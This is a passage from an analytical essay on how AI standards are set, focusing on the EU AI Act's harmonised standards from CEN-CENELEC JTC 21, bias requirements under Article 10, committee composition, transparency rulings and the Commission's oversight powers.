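The largest companies may not need a committee to set standards. Nitzberg and Zysman (2022), in *Algorithms, data, and platforms*, argue that dominant digital platform firms set the rules for data and algorithms in practice unless governments specifically regulate them. Other companies have to adapt whether or not they had a say. Büthe and Mattli's classification would group such rules with de facto standards like Microsoft Windows rather than with ISO standards, and a better position inside SC 42 does little to change them. Clingendael also finds that de facto standards spread when technology changes quickly, because companies build market share before regulators act. Nitzberg and Zysman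 would therefore regulate the platform firms above all.

Büthe and colleagues agree that private initiatives have gone much further than governments in making AI rules across borders. They leave open whether such rules can achieve much unless governments take part and enforce them. Mueller (2026) considers private standards the best of the imperfect options because they adapt faster than laws and spread more easily across borders. Mueller also discusses their weaknesses, including the risk of setting a standard too early and doubts about legitimacy. The history of trade law supports Büthe and colleagues' more cautious view. The Codex standard on sardines could decide a dispute only because governments had signed a treaty that gave such standards legal weight.

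### A divided digital world

Büthe and colleagues warn that rivalry could split the digital world into an American and a Chinese bloc, perhaps with a third in Europe. They do not know whether systems in different blocs would still work together. In one scenario, which they credit to Andrea Renda, the blocs share their technical infrastructure but have very different applications and content. Nitzberg and Zysman think governments should aim for this kind of interoperability, because countries with such different political and economic systems will not agree on a single set of rules.

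The essay *Digital Disintegration* presents the split as already under way, citing export controls on advanced chips, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms, all outside multilateral institutions. It also gives a different cause, which is that governments are trying to confront the power of a few private AI companies. Both explanations can be true, since a government that fears a foreign rival has more reason to fear that rival's companies.

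The chip controls fit poorly with Renda's scenario because they divide the hardware that all AI systems run on, which is part of the infrastructure the blocs were supposed to share. In SC 42, meanwhile, American and Chinese experts still work on common terms and methods.

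## The EU AI Act and the bodies that write its standards

SC 42 writes international standards, but the EU AI Act gives legal effect to standards written by another committee, JTC 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Companies that follow JTC 21's standards can more easily show that they comply with the Act. The committee, which is mostly closed, therefore works out much of what the Act means in practice, and critics doubt that it should have this role.

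### From Article 10 to a company's desk

The Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and Article 10 sets requirements for the data used to build it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess, and as free of errors as possible. A company that sells such software must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them. Article 10 does not specify how representative the data must be or how to measure bias.

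Since 1985, EU product law has set "essential requirements" in legislation and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The procedure starts with a formal request from the European Commission to one or more standards bodies, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and amended it in 2025. The request covers ten areas, one of which is data quality, including bias.

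Experts in JTC 21 then write a draft. They can start from an ISO or IEC standard if a suitable one exists, because CEN and CENELEC have cooperation agreements with both organisations. One of the committee's projects covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Once a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through the national standards bodies in a public enquiry. Under the normal procedure, those bodies vote on the final text.

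Next, the Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the Act and the original request. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only this reference creates the presumption of conformity. If the company prepares its data and tests for bias as the standard prescribes, the authorities must presume that it meets the parts of Article 10 that the standard covers.

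Calling the standards voluntary is correct but a little misleading. A company may comply in some other way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough. For some biometric systems, a provider may assess its own system only if it fully applies the standards. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

### One finished standard

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). When Parliament's research service last updated the timeline, on 21 October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, was the only harmonised standard out. The others were still in development. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es'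 *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The recruitment company can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for its data.

The delay has changed the law. In late 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes. Under this proposal, a private committee's progress would have helped determine when an EU law took effect. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and set new dates. The rules for uses such as recruitment, most of which were due to apply in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's research service names the missing standards as one reason for the postponement.

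By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025 that they would speed up their AI work. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) cites a headline from the news service MLex that described this as a pause in the consensus process. The Commission now wants to shorten the procedure generally. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports on a plan to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and let other organisations contribute.

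### Who sits in JTC 21

Hennessy and Mügge report that JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, more than any other CEN-CENELEC technical committee. In November 2025 they counted 40 projects, finished or under way, of which 31 were meant to become harmonised standards. The experts join through national standards bodies and include academics, civil society groups and many people from large technology companies.

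It is much harder to establish how many of the experts come from each kind of employer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that big technology companies prevail. The European Commission responded by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

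The Commission gives no response rate and no separate figure for each group. An "independent" could be a consultant with company clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they work for. The Commission has no official statistics of its own. The committee's online membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or employer. Even a reliable headcount would not distinguish experts who rarely attend from those who write the drafts.

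Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, requires the standards bodies to encourage small firms and civil society to take part. It also allows the EU to fund organisations that represent them. The European Commission gives these annual averages, which cover all standardisation work and not just AI:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
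| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness |

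The Commission consults these organisations before it requests a standard, and their experts can help draft it. The national bodies cast the formal vote.

According to the Commission, the grants offset most of the organisations' costs for staff, coordination and reporting. But its own evaluation of the regulation found that the organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the way the standards bodies are run, and a lack of people who understand standardisation. A small AI company that wants its own seat has to spare an engineer for the work, possibly for years. The grants have helped the organisations get seats, and two of them lead groups within JTC 21, but the other obstacles remain. This record supports Büthe's later caution about public funding more than the optimism of his 2011 book with Mattli.

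Büthe's own evidence on the Act concerns an earlier stage, the lobbying over the law itself. In a note to the 2022 essay, he and his co-authors cite representatives of German works councils, the elected bodies that speak for employees inside a company, who reported that employers were trying to narrow the Act's definition of AI. If the employers had succeeded, the Act might not have covered some software that assesses workers, and no standard on bias would have mattered for that software. The note gives only one side's account, and it is not evidence of who has influence in JTC 21. But it suggests that a trade union focused on the standards could miss a more important argument about which systems the Act covers.

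### Who should decide how much bias is acceptable

Bias is hard to leave to technical experts because statistics cannot determine which of two outcomes is fairer. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job that requires a certificate, and 50 of the younger and 30 of the older applicants have it. Software that picks exactly the people with the certificate makes no mistakes, but it selects 50% of the younger group and 30% of the older. To select 40% of each, it would have to reject ten younger applicants who have the certificate and accept ten older ones who do not.

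Hennessy and Mügge argue that how much bias a system may keep is an ethical question outside the technical expertise of standards bodies. Earlier product laws mostly dealt with safety, but the AI Act is also supposed to protect fundamental rights. Critics therefore object that a private committee is making political choices on behalf of people who mostly do not know it exists, with little democratic or judicial oversight.

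Discrimination law already rules out some answers for the committee. The committee could also require each company to choose a measure of bias, justify it and document the results. That would avoid settling the question for everyone, but it would leave the choice to companies and make them less certain about what the authorities will accept.

The problem is harder because, under the Commission's checklist for assessing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but also avoid interpreting the law. It is difficult to see how a committee could do both for a phrase like "sufficiently representative".

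Defenders reply that the work needs industry's expertise. The European Commission points out that companies know the technology and are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to have companies on the committee, particularly for questions such as how to test a system reliably, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much harm the public should accept.

The appeal to consensus has a similar weakness, because the people most affected by a hiring system rarely take part in the discussions. Although nobody has to use a harmonised standard, a small company without lawyers may feel it has little choice.

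Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answers that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not a reason to keep the public from knowing who the experts work for. The Commission says only that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

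### What the courts have decided

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the critics' case. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it. The Court also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

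The Commission refused a request from two non-profit organisations for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toys. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law for free. The ruling is a problem for standards bodies that earn money by selling their texts.

Neither ruling gave the public access to the drafting. The European Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission's earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standardisation and mentioned the WTO's principles.

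The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, read the case law more cautiously. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the public case record for the European Commission (2026) reply. But she also asked the Commission for more transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

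The timing of public comment matters as much as access to the text. Citizens can comment during the public enquiry, but Büthe and Mattli found that in ISO this stage comes too late to change a standard's basic approach. If JTC 21 works the same way, free access to the finished text will help people comply with a standard or criticise it, but not shape it.

### How much control the Commission has

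The Commission's review is the best answer to the charge that private bodies make law by themselves. Hennessy and Mügge describe ways to influence standards bodies, from setting legal conditions and withdrawing authority to funding and persuasion. The Commission has more power over CEN and CENELEC, which EU law formally recognises as standard-setters, than over ISO and IEC, whose cooperation it has to win.

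Seven European Commission officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission says they explain the Act and do not help draft the standards. Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has, by its own admission, interfered in exceptional ways, especially over fundamental rights. Both accounts can be true, because experts have good reason to rewrite a text if an official warns that the Commission is unlikely to cite it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because Hennessy and Mügge's ten interviews were off the record and other researchers cannot check them.

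There is better evidence that the Commission examines the results. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their detail, scope and coherence. The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, could satisfy the Act's requirements for quality management, and decided that it could not because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and in how they define risk. ISO's management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act is concerned with harm. The EU may need this argument if another WTO member asks why it did not use the international standard.

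The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content. It can refuse to cite a standard, but companies then have to wait even longer. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to adopt common specifications itself if the requested standards arrive late or do not adequately protect fundamental rights. Like the standards, these specifications create a presumption of conformity. A public authority would then make the political choice about bias.

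One objection to common specifications is that they could bypass international standards. CEN and CENELEC have formal ties to ISO and IEC, and their national members often sit in both systems. Commission officials, who would write the common specifications, have no comparable link. Where the TBT Agreement applies, the EU would still have to use relevant international standards, but the officials might take less notice of them.

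In February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications, although the standards were already late. It preferred to consider guidance for companies, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its proposal of October 2026 would clarify when it can use common specifications as a back-up. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, presents the proposal as a new regulation that would replace the existing one, and reports that OpenForum Europe welcomed its publication. The Commission has reason to be careful with this power. Hennessy and Mügge warn that using its strongest tools could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. Companies may also send fewer experts to help write standards if they expect officials to replace the result.

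### Büthe and Mattli's theory applied to JTC 21

Applying Büthe and Mattli's theory to JTC 21 goes beyond their own findings. Büthe's explanation of why governments delegate fits the Act quite well, since the EU also needed outside expertise. The EU also had to choose an agent. The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC rather than to ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, which companies can join directly.

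Büthe also found that food standards became more contentious after they gained legal force. JTC 21's quarrels and missed deadlines look similar, but they have other possible causes: the subject is new, the committee is huge, and the Commission changed its request during the work.

Under the theory, companies that joined early should have an advantage. JTC 21 began work almost two years before the formal request and three years before the Act became law, so early members had plenty of time to influence the scope of the standards. No public data show which companies used that time, or whether their proposals survived.

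The theory's emphasis on a company's home country is harder to apply. Institutional complementarity should help European companies, because their national bodies fit the international system well. But an American company with a European subsidiary can often join through a national body in Europe. If such companies do as well in JTC 21 as European ones, access to the European system would matter more than nationality.

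The Commission's role fits Büthe and Mattli's theory least. They found that governments played little part in ISO and IEC, but the Commission requests the AI standards, attends the meetings and decides whether the results gain legal effect. Their account could still hold for other standards, because only about 20% of CEN and CENELEC's roughly 19,000 standards support EU legislation, and the Commission has much less reason to intervene in the rest.

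None of this shows who influences the standard on bias. Small Business Standards leads an important working group, and large technology companies have many experts on the committee, but either could still lose the arguments that matter to it. The working documents that could show who has influence are confidential.
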